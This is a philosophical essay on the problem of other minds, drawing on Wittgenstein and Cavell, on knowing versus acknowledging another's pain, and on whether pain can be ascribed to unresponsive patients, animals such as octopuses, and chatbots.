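Some people are better than others at judging whether an expression of feeling is genuine. People can learn this through experience but not by taking a course, and someone more experienced can sometimes give them "the right tip". For example, a grandmother might tell new parents to worry more about a long silence before a cry than about loud cries. Wittgenstein says that there are rules for such judgments, but that they do not form a system and only experienced people can apply them correctly.

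This idea is easy to abuse. A policeman who claims he can sense when people are lying may only be prejudiced against those who avoid his eye. Wittgenstein says that imponderable evidence about a chemical's structure would still have to be confirmed by consequences that we *can* weigh. Similarly, documents may confirm an expert's feeling that a painting is genuine. The mother can earn the man's trust if the cries she takes seriously usually turn out to involve a bruise, and the others don't.

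Some disagreements about other people will remain. Wittgenstein imagines being "sure, *sure*" that someone is not pretending, while a third person is not sure. He doubts that he could always convince the third person, or that, if he couldn't, the third person must have made a mistake in reasoning or observation.

### Is this uncertainty a defect?

Mathematicians rarely quarrel over the result of a calculation. Wittgenstein calls this an important fact, because without it we would have no concept of mathematical certainty. In a passage from *Last Writings* that Vaaja quotes, he says there can't be a long dispute in court about what a sum comes to, but there can be one about whether someone was irritated. For him, the difference is that we nearly always find out the answer to the sum, but often do not find out whether someone was irritated. He does not conclude that we can know the one and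 not the other.

Wittgenstein insists that in other cases we are completely certain. He says he can be as certain of someone else's sensations as of any fact. When an objector suggests that he is only shutting his eyes in the face of doubt, he replies, "They are shut."

Wittgenstein regards the remaining uncertainty as part of the practice of judging people, not a defect in our knowledge of them. Vaaja calls it a "constitutive" difference between this kind of knowledge and others. On this view, if we could settle whether someone was glad as mechanically as we add up a bill, we would no longer be talking about gladness as we now understand it.

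One might object that people have sometimes mistaken ignorance for a special kind of judgement. For centuries, courts decided who a child's father was from family likeness, dates and gossip. They had no reliable procedure, some judges were shrewder than others, and reasonable people disagreed. Blood tests and DNA tests later made it obvious that the courts had simply lacked information. The sceptic can say that we are in the same position with other people's feelings, except that we will never have a test.

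Wittgenstein's claim is more convincing for some feelings than for others. Even if we knew everything someone said, did and thought during a meeting, there might be no definite answer to whether they were irritated, and we would not be missing any information. But a pain in the knee seems more definite. If the mother says the child isn't hurt and the man says the child is, one of them is presumably wrong, even if both have judged as well as anyone could. Wittgenstein explains why we should not expect proofs about other people's feelings, but he does not show that we never miss a fact about someone's pain.

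### Three differences between oneself and others

Vaaja identifies three apparent asymmetries between what people know about themselves and what they know about others. They concern doubt, description and evidence, and Vaaja thinks Wittgenstein opposed the usual view of each.

The child cannot be wrong about whether her knee hurts, but the man can be. Wittgenstein accepts this difference but, as we saw with avowals, denies that it comes from her having a better view of the pain. His account redescribes the difference without removing it.

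People often feel that they know more about their experiences than they can put into words. David Hume noticed that no description will give the taste of pineapple to someone who has never eaten any. Vaaja, following the philosopher Olli Lagerspetz, replies that descriptions are not meant to do this. Someone who wants to know the taste needs a piece of pineapple, but a description can help her guess whether she will like it. A patient who tells her doctor where the pain is, how bad it is and when it began may have told him everything he needs, even if the same words would not be enough for a poem. Vaaja argues that nothing would count as a complete description apart from any purpose, so our inability to give one is not a failure.

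Wittgenstein says one person can be "a complete enigma" to another, as we may find in a foreign country with strange traditions, even if we speak the language. Vaaja takes him to mean that we fail to understand such people because we do not share enough of their lives, not because their experiences are impossible to describe.

This seems to remove the complaint that language falls short of experience. But someone who makes this complaint may really want to know whether pineapple tastes the same to other people as it does to her, and she will not learn that by understanding descriptions better.

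For Wittgenstein, the man has evidence of the child's pain in what she does, but the child, who feels the pain, has no evidence of it, though it is natural to think that hers is direct and his only indirect. In another remark that Vaaja quotes from *Last Writings*, Wittgenstein says that the other person has evidence for my mental state and "I do not". I don't need any, because I don't find out about my pains at all. Vaaja concludes that we do learn about other people's sensations from their behaviour, but that we should not say we learn about them *only* from their behaviour, as if we lacked some better evidence.

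This removes the comparison between two kinds of evidence but does not show that the man's evidence is good enough. A woman who has lived in a village all her life can find the church without a map, so it would be a mistake to say she has a better map than a visitor. The visitor may still wonder whether his own map is accurate.

### What criteria can settle

Stanley Cavell believed that many ordinary language philosophers had dismissed the sceptic too quickly. In *Knowing and Acknowledging*, first published in 1969, Cavell (2012) argues that we misuse appeals to what people ordinarily say if we treat them as an immediate refutation of scepticism. Such appeals have authority only if people of any philosophical view, including sceptics, can accept them.

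In *The Claim of Reason* (1979), Cavell explained why criteria cannot refute the sceptic either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, criteria do not tell us of a thing's existence but "of something like its identity". Of the two girls who fell off the climbing frame, Ada was hurt and Bea was acting. McDowell holds that Bea only seems to meet the criterion of pain. On Cavell's view, she does meet it, because she is acting as if she is in pain, not afraid or hungry. The man can use his criteria to tell what her behaviour counts as an expression of, but not whether she feels anything.

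Vaaja notes that Cavell was opposing a reading he found in Malcolm and Albritton, according to which criteria can establish with certainty that someone is in pain. An advantage of Cavell's account is that it explains why the sceptic can know how to use the word "pain" and still have his doubt, because criteria cannot settle what he doubts.

We also cannot learn from criteria which things have feelings in the first place. Minar, in *The Problem of Other Minds Here and There*, emphasises Cavell's point that criteria work only as long as people accept and use them. If someone refuses to apply any words for feelings to the child because he thinks criteria cannot reach her inner life, we cannot make him do so by offering another criterion. Cavell thinks this person is rejecting his own response to her as a living being. The sceptic may accept this description but will still ask whether that response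 is correct.

### The father behind the newspaper

Suppose the child's father is sitting at the other end of the bench with a newspaper. He hears her fall, looks up, sees that her knee is bleeding and goes back to reading. If asked, he would say she had hurt herself. A deaf man with his back to the playground doesn't help her either, but he doesn't know she has fallen.

Cavell would say that the father knows about his daughter's pain but fails to *acknowledge* it. In a passage that Minar quotes, Cavell describes ignorance as "an absence of something, a blank", and a failure to acknowledge someone as the presence of something, such as indifference, callousness or exhaustion. More information about the knee would therefore not help the father to do better.

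Cavell introduces the difference between knowing something and acknowledging it with the example of being late, which Witherspoon's *From Deflection to Acknowledgment* (2024) develops. A lecturer hurrying to class looks at his watch and knows that he is late. He can start teaching as if nothing had happened, or he can say "I know I'm late" and apologise. If he apologises, he accepts that his lateness matters to the students, and they can ask him whether it will happen again. So acknowledging that he is late requires more than knowing it, though acknowledging it does not guarantee that he will be on time next week.

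The father holds up the newspaper so that he won't catch his daughter's eye, which he would have no reason to do if he took her for a machine. Even he has what Wittgenstein calls "an attitude towards a soul", which Wittgenstein contrasts with the *opinion* that someone has a soul. People form opinions from evidence and sometimes change them, but the father never concluded that his daughter was conscious. He takes it for granted when he teases her, makes promises to her and now avoids her. Wittgenstein asks what information we would give someone by telling him that a friend is not an automaton. At most, he would learn that the friend always behaves like a human being, and not occasionally like a machine.

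But an attitude can be misplaced. Visitors to a waxworks sometimes mistake a wax attendant for a person and ask it for directions. They soon discover their mistake because it does not answer, whereas the sceptic imagines a mistake that nobody could discover. Wittgenstein's distinction explains why we did not need an argument to start treating people as conscious, but it does not show that we are right to do so.

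### Where the doubt comes from

Cavell thinks the sceptic begins with something true and important. I may be suffering when nobody else is, without anyone knowing or caring. Other people may also be suffering without my knowing, which Cavell finds equally appalling. But the sceptic then becomes absorbed in whether two people can have the same pain. Cavell calls this a *deflection*, because the sceptic has turned from a painful fact to a philosophical puzzle. Witherspoon finds a good example in Ayer, who mentions that people may baffle or deceive us, suggests that we might get to know them better, and then turns to telepathy.

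To show that the puzzle is beside the point, Cavell imagines two brothers, First and Second. Whenever someone whips First, Second writhes in agony too, even if he is miles away, and Second never suffers unless First does. Cavell says that the brothers have literally the same pain. But First cannot tell just from feeling it that Second is in pain. He has to ask Second or watch him, as anyone else would. And Second isn't aware of the pain as someone else's, because he can no longer contrast "his pain" with "my pain".

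The machine that gave the man on the bench a pain in the knee failed for a similar reason. Ayer concludes from such cases that a certain kind of knowledge is impossible. Cavell draws the more interesting conclusion that even if we had this knowledge, it would not give us what we wanted.

Witherspoon suggests that scepticism about other minds appeals to us because it gives us an excuse. A man who failed to notice that his colleague was upset may find it easier to say that nobody can *really* know whether a colleague is upset. Cavell says that the sceptic treats "a metaphysical finitude as an intellectual lack", meaning that he mistakes the fact that we are separate people for a gap in our knowledge. Trying to close this supposed gap may do harm. *I Want to Know More About You* (2018), an essay on Roman Polanski's film *Chinatown*, asks whether a consuming desire to know someone can prevent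 us from acknowledging them.

If Cavell is right, the problem of other minds is about how we respond to other people rather than what we can know about them.

### Diagnosis or change of subject?

The sceptic will complain that he asked whether the child is in pain, and Cavell instead told him why he asked. A man might ask his doctor whether a lump is malignant because he is always anxious about his health. If the doctor explained only the anxiety, the man would still not know whether he had cancer.

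Some philosophers inspired by Cavell openly shift the question from what we can know about others to how we should treat them. Cashell (2011) argues in *New Criteria for Pain* that even if our belief in other minds is not justified as knowledge, this does not morally justify adopting the sceptic's attitude. There is a moral case for treating the child as if she were in pain, since comforting a child who feels nothing does little harm and ignoring one in agony would be terrible. This gives us a reason to comfort her, but it is not evidence that she is in pain.

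Cavell denies that he is replacing knowledge with something else. According to Minar, he offers acknowledgement as an *interpretation* of knowing. Witherspoon explains why a replacement would not be enough. Suppose you tell a friend that your heart is broken, and she replies that, strictly speaking, she cannot confirm that you are in emotional pain, but she will behave as though you were. Then she hands you a tissue. This would be infuriating, and it might be worse if she hid her doubts and you found out later. We want other people to know how we feel, not just to treat us well.

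This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that kind behaviour is all we need, but it also helps the sceptic. If acknowledging pain requires knowing about it, then to doubt that we know about other people's pain is also to doubt that we ever acknowledge it. If the child feels nothing, the man can still comfort her, but there is no pain for him to acknowledge.

Cavell partly concedes the sceptic's point. Witherspoon says that Cavell offers no refutation of scepticism. Cavell accepts that relying on other people leaves him exposed, and that what he takes himself to know about them may be wrong. Witherspoon adds that philosophers tend to picture us as observers gathering evidence about each other, though we usually learn what people feel by talking to them. People can deceive us in conversation, and Cavell describes himself as "occupying the space of trust". He also thinks that doubt about other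 people is more a part of ordinary life than doubt about tables. Vaaja reports him as saying, "I can live my scepticism." Someone might live for years without quite believing in other people's suffering, but could hardly doubt for a day that the floor is there.

Cavell also makes the bolder claim that if he does not acknowledge someone's suffering, he does not know what that person's "being in pain" means. In *Zhenzhi and Acknowledgment in Wang Yangming and Stanley Cavell*, Day likewise takes him to hold that knowing another person's pain requires acknowledging it. If so, the sceptic cannot first settle whether someone is in pain and then decide how to respond. But this is hard to reconcile with the case of the lecturer, who knows that he is late whether or not he acknowledges it. It also seems false of the father with the newspaper, and of a torturer, who knows that his victim is in pain.

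Minar's account suggests a weaker and more plausible version. Cavell regards acknowledgement as a part of human life that shows in our failures as much as in our successes, so the father who avoids his daughter is already responding to her pain. Someone who could not see that pain calls for a response at all would lack our concept of pain. But the sceptic can agree. He knows how he ought to respond if the child is in pain, and doubts only that anyone can know she is.

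So the complaint is fair about radical doubt. Cavell may well be right about what draws people to the question, but the question remains even when they understand why they asked it. His diagnosis applies better to less radical doubts, which people often do use as excuses.

Even these doubts are sometimes about a matter of fact, as they were for the surgeons who operated on newborns. In the 1980s researchers measured babies' stress hormones during surgery and found that stronger anaesthetics reduced them, which helped persuade doctors to change their practice. Cavell could say that the surgeons could hear the babies crying and that their theory helped them not to respond. That may be true of some of them, but the surgeons needed factual knowledge as well as a different response.

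## What of beings that do not behave as we do?

We learn the word "pain" among people who wince and cry out, and it is not obvious how far beyond them the word applies. Newborns cry when something hurts them, but an octopus doesn't, and neither does a patient who has lain motionless since a car crash. A chatbot can write "That hurts!" without having a body to injure.

Wittgenstein says in §281 that only a living human being, and what behaves like one, can be said to have sensations, to see or be blind, to hear or be deaf, or to be conscious or unconscious. He might mean that nothing else can feel, or only that it makes no sense to say that anything else does.

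### The stone and the fly

The list suggests that Wittgenstein is talking about what we can say. Being blind, deaf or unconscious means lacking something, but nobody would call a stone blind, even though it lacks sight. So on this reading, a creature's likeness to a human being makes it sensible to ask whether it is in pain, but doesn't show that it is.

The objector with the talking pot thinks that a fairy tale says something false but not nonsensical. Wittgenstein replies that it is not so simple, and asks whether we have a clear idea of when we would say that a pot had talked. Children at play say that a doll is in pain, but he calls this a secondary use of the word. He imagines people who pity *only* dolls, and compares them with children who have never heard of trains but have learned from others to play at trains. These children could play the game, but it would not make the same sense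 to them as it does to us.

In §283 Wittgenstein considers a harder case, in which I have frightful pains and turn to stone while they last. It seems that I could imagine this, since with my eyes shut I might not notice the change. He asks in what sense the *stone* would then have the pains. Nothing would connect them with this stone rather than the one next to it, and he even asks why the pain needs an owner here at all. That is a good reason not to say that the stone is in pain, but it doesn't show that the pain would stop.

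Next Wittgenstein tells us to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, which he finds as odd as ascribing them to a number. If we then look at a wriggling fly, the difficulty vanishes and "pain seems able to get a foothold". Someone may object that movement alone cannot make so great a difference, but he answers that this is a change "from quantity to quality". He seems to mean that enough differences in how things move can add up to a difference in kind. He is describing how the fly strikes us, and doesn't say that it is in pain.

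He treats machines in the same way. In §359 he asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, and responds by asking whether we should call the human body such a machine, since it comes as close as possible to being one. In §360 an imagined speaker insists that a machine surely cannot think. Wittgenstein denies that this is an empirical statement, as it would be if someone had examined all the machines and found that none of them thinks. We say that something thinks only if it is a human being or like one, though we also say it of dolls and spirits. He doesn't say how great the likeness has to be, and nothing in these remarks rules out a machine for being made of metal.

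A critic may reply that there could be pains where we cannot sensibly speak of them. Wittgenstein can point out that the critic has just tried to speak of them. This answer works well for stones, because nobody can explain what it would be for a stone to be in pain. It is weaker for things that resemble us in some ways but not in others.

### Patients who do not respond

Some people with severe brain injuries open their eyes and have periods of sleep and waking, but do nothing that is clearly voluntary. Doctors call this a vegetative state. In 2006 the British neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues reported on one such patient. They first used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain, to scan healthy volunteers who were imagining playing tennis or walking through their homes. The two tasks produced patterns so distinct that the researchers could tell which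 one a volunteer was doing. They then gave the patient the same instructions and found the same two patterns in her brain. They concluded that she was aware, had understood the instructions and had chosen to cooperate.

Nachev and Hacker (2010), in *Covert cognition in the persistent vegetative state*, reject this conclusion. Imagining tennis activates the brain's supplementary motor area, but so does watching other people act, or refraining from acting. Some people with damage to the parietal lobe show strong activity in the visual parts of the brain in response to things they do not notice. If the patient had chosen not to cooperate, her scan would have looked like that of someone who was unable to, so the experiment could not show that she had made a choice. Nachev and Hacker also reject the claim that awareness is the best explanation of the scan. We can infer from wet grass that it has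 rained because we know what usually wets grass, but we don't know how brain activity is related to thought in people with injuries like hers.

They are right that the scan doesn't prove she was aware. But the two patterns appeared when the researchers asked for them, and any rival explanation has to account for this. Later work has also partly met the demand for evidence of choice. In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and others reported that one patient could answer questions about his family by imagining tennis for one answer and his home for the other. He answered five of six questions correctly, and his scan showed no clear answer to the sixth.

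Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied how common such hidden responses are, using results from 353 adults at six centres. Examiners tested each patient at the bedside, and researchers then gave commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" while recording brain activity with functional MRI, scalp electrodes, or both. Of the 241 patients who had not visibly followed any command, 60 (25%) responded to commands on at least one of these brain tests. About half of those 60 had already shown some other sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes.

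Of the 112 other patients, who had followed commands or spoken intelligibly at the bedside, only 43 (38%) passed a brain test, so a patient who fails one may still be aware. The tasks are demanding because patients must keep them up for minutes, and the researchers set strict thresholds to avoid false positives. The proportion of hidden responses also varied from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, so the 25% figure may not hold for patients who don't respond at the bedside in general.

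None of this is direct evidence about pain. A patient who follows these commands can understand speech, remember an instruction and concentrate. She can probably also feel pain, but Nachev and Hacker warn that an injury may destroy one ability and spare another. It would be a much worse mistake to infer that a patient who can't follow commands feels no pain than to assume that one who can follow them does. Newborns feel pain, and they can't follow commands either.

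Doctors at the bedside have to rely on other signs. Wade and Hanrahan (2025), in *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?*, list purposeless movements, facial expressions, sounds, tears and a racing heart. *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* describes a more elaborate test on 61 patients. Researchers repeatedly gave a harmless stimulus together with a painful one and checked whether the patient came to expect the pain. Only 1 of 24 vegetative patients did, compared with 10 of 11 in a group who showed clearer signs of awareness. But the other 23 vegetative patients may have felt the pain each time without learning to expect it.

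The best evidence would be something close to an avowal. In 2012 Owen asked Scott Routley, a Canadian who had seemed to be in a vegetative state for twelve years, whether he was in pain. The scan indicated that his answer was no. Nachev and Hacker accept that a patient could in principle tell us about his pains in a code of this kind, as some paralysed people do by blinking. But they think a single yes or no is weak evidence, because it may be due to chance and because we can't tell a mistake in the code from a mistake in the thought.

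Is there a fact about a silent patient's pain that our practice has not settled? Nachev and Hacker say that if an experience does not show itself in any way, we can neither assert nor deny anything about it. They also say that without behaviour we have no standard for applying the word "pain", so we cannot check whether a brain scan detects pain.

But a woman may wake during an operation while the drugs that paralyse her muscles are still working. She feels the knife and cannot move. The next day she tells the surgeon, and we believe her. Nachev and Hacker can allow for this, because they say that the link between an experience and the outside world need not be there at the same time as the experience. If a second woman woke in the same way but died before she could tell anyone, it would be absurd to say there was no fact about whether she was in agony.

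So in this case the answer is yes, which favours the view that the problem of other minds has been relocated. The surgeon can agree with everyone else about how to use the word "pain" and still not know whether the second woman felt the knife. A follower of Wittgenstein can reply that this is an ordinary unknown fact, like what Queen Victoria remembered just before she died. The woman was a human being, she would have screamed if she could, and nothing about her pain was hidden in principle. That seems right, and it also means that "pain" can be true of someone when nobody has any way of finding out.

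The reply is harder to apply to a patient whose injury has left her unable to scream. Nachev and Hacker suggest that we stop classifying such patients as "conscious" or "unconscious" and instead list what each of them can and cannot do. This is sensible because "conscious" is a vague word. But a nurse who is about to move a patient's broken arm wants to know whether it will hurt the patient, and she may not be able to tell from a list of abilities.

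### Animals

A dog that has cut its paw yelps, limps and licks the wound. We can see that it is hurt without needing a theory, because so much of its behaviour is like ours. In §357 Wittgenstein notes that we do not say that a dog may be talking to itself, and asks whether this is because we know its soul so well. He answers that one might say so, since to see a living thing's behaviour is to see its soul. The dog's yelp is a natural expression of pain, but nothing it does would count as talking to itself.

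Movement can be a misleading sign of pain in animals less like us. In 1853 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger showed that a headless frog will still wipe acid off its side with its foot, so wriggling and wiping may be reflexes. Insects can also fail to react when we would expect them to. In 1984 the biologist Craig Eisemann and his colleagues described a locust that went on feeding while a mantis was eating it.

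Researchers therefore look for behaviour that a simple reflex would not explain, such as tending a wound. In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook reported that octopuses injected with acid in one arm stripped the skin from that spot with their beaks. They later avoided the chamber where they had been after the injection, though they had preferred it before, and came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic.

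Another kind of evidence is a trade-off between avoiding harm and keeping something valuable. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to leave a less preferred type of shell than a preferred one. A reflex would presumably have been the same in either shell, so the crabs seem to have weighed the shock against the loss of the shell. This doesn't show that the shock hurt, since we could program a robot to make the same trade-off.

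A 2021 report for the British government combined evidence of this sort with facts about nervous systems. Murray Shanahan, who works on artificial intelligence at Google DeepMind and Imperial College London, notes in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) that octopuses met seven of the report's eight criteria with high confidence, and that a 2022 law recognised them as sentient. He uses the octopus to illustrate an approach he takes from Wittgenstein. Scientists studied octopuses, divers spent years with them, and protesters opposed plans for an octopus farm. Through all this, many people began to talk about octopuses as conscious. They relied on what anyone could observe, and nobody had to enter an octopus's mind.

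On this view, we have extended a concept rather than discovered a hidden fact. Something similar happened in New York in 1818, when a jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil and therefore subject to an inspection tax. The witnesses largely agreed that whales breathe air and suckle their young. The jury decided that whales were fish, and later generations have preferred to say that they are not. Nobody thinks the jury missed some further fact about whales, beyond their lungs and their milk.

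Shanahan thinks that once we know everything about an octopus's behaviour and nerves, the only remaining question is how to talk about it. His opponent thinks we may still not know whether the acid hurt. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, whom Shanahan mentions, denies that octopuses are sentient, on the grounds that they do not think of one another as selves. Humphrey knows the experiments described in the government report, and his disagreement with it does not seem to be about the meaning of a word.

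I think Humphrey and his opponents disagree about a fact. If acid hurts octopuses, it hurt them long before 2022, and it would have gone on hurting them if Parliament had voted the other way. Shanahan can accept the first point, because once we apply a word to octopuses we apply it to their ancestors too, but the second is more awkward for him. He can say that a different vote would have been unreasonable because it ignored public evidence, but that doesn't explain why the octopuses would still have been in pain.

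His view is more attractive in the case of the locust, which keeps feeding while another animal is eating it. The locust may have a state that is like pain in some ways and not in others, and perhaps there is no definite answer to whether that state is pain. But even here it is hard to believe that the answer could depend on what we decide to say.

### Machines that use the word "pain"

A chatbot learns the word "pain" from text. Its language model is trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing, and so learns when people say "ouch" and what they say to a friend with a migraine. The chatbot has no knee and, unlike the child in §244, has never cried, so when it writes "My knee hurts", the words don't take the place of crying. People born unable to feel pain also learn the word from others, but they get hungry and tired and live among the people whose pain they talk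 about. The chatbot is more like children who play at trains without ever having heard of a train.

A chatbot's fluency is therefore weak evidence that it feels pain. Pain is the best explanation of the child's words when she says in the playground that her knee hurts, but the human writing a chatbot has learned from is enough to explain why it writes the same thing.

Shanahan goes further and denies that a chatbot is even a candidate for consciousness. He argues that we speak of consciousness in a world we share with others, where we can look at the same things, hand each other objects and see what someone approaches or avoids. We can encounter an octopus in this way by diving, but not a chatbot, because it has no body. Giving it images, memory or a web browser makes no difference. A robot would be a candidate, and a virtual character that pursued its own goals among the objects in its world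 might be one too.

He then imagines that people spend so much time with such characters that they come to call them conscious, and that scientists who study them broadly agree. In his view, there would be nothing more to know. The community might change its mind if it learned more about how the characters worked, just as someone who hears a scream stops worrying when she finds that it was a recording. But the person who finds the tape recorder does more than adopt a new way of talking, because she concludes that nobody was in pain in the first place.

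Other philosophers focus on our attitudes. Mollema (2024), in *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User*, quotes Martin Stokhof's suggestion that if we grow up with AI much as we grow up with people, we will have the same attitude towards both. Mollema thinks this explains why people ascribe feelings to chatbots, but regards doing so as a "functionalist temptation" because it treats a machine that produces language as a living thing that uses it. On this view, words for feelings would properly apply to an artificial being only if it had to keep itself alive, as we do. This fits Wittgenstein's example of the wriggling fly in §284 well, although he never says that an artificial being must meet this condition.

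Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, is more willing to consider extending the language of consciousness to chatbots, but it is hard to say what would be conscious. When a chatbot writes "I", the word could refer to the underlying model, to the program now running in a data centre, or to this one conversation, which a user can pause, copy or edit. Wittgenstein raises a similar problem in §361 when he asks where a chair would be if it talked to itself. Shanahan concludes that there is no right answer to whether such a thing is conscious, and that we can hope at most for an answer that satisfies us as a convention.

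*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) starts from a similar difficulty but draws a different lesson. People ask what "the AI" feels before establishing that the phrase refers to anything that could feel. The paper proposes first identifying a particular physical process as the possible subject. It adds that even extraordinary behaviour "settles surprisingly little about phenomenal consciousness", meaning what an experience feels like. If this is true, a whole society could use the best public evidence to agree on whether a machine is conscious and still be wrong.

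Shanahan would answer that this worry depends on the idea of a private, hidden feeling, which he thinks Wittgenstein's remarks on private language have removed. But those remarks show at most that nobody can give a word meaning just by attending to a sensation. They don't show that there is a fact about whether something is in pain only if people could agree on it. Shanahan has a better argument about chatbots. If nobody can say which thing would be in pain, asking whether a chatbot is in pain may be like asking whether it is five o'clock on the sun. That argument would not apply to a robot that limped, guarded its damaged leg and gave up a reward to protect it, because we would know which thing we were asking about. We could still be wrong about whether its leg hurt.
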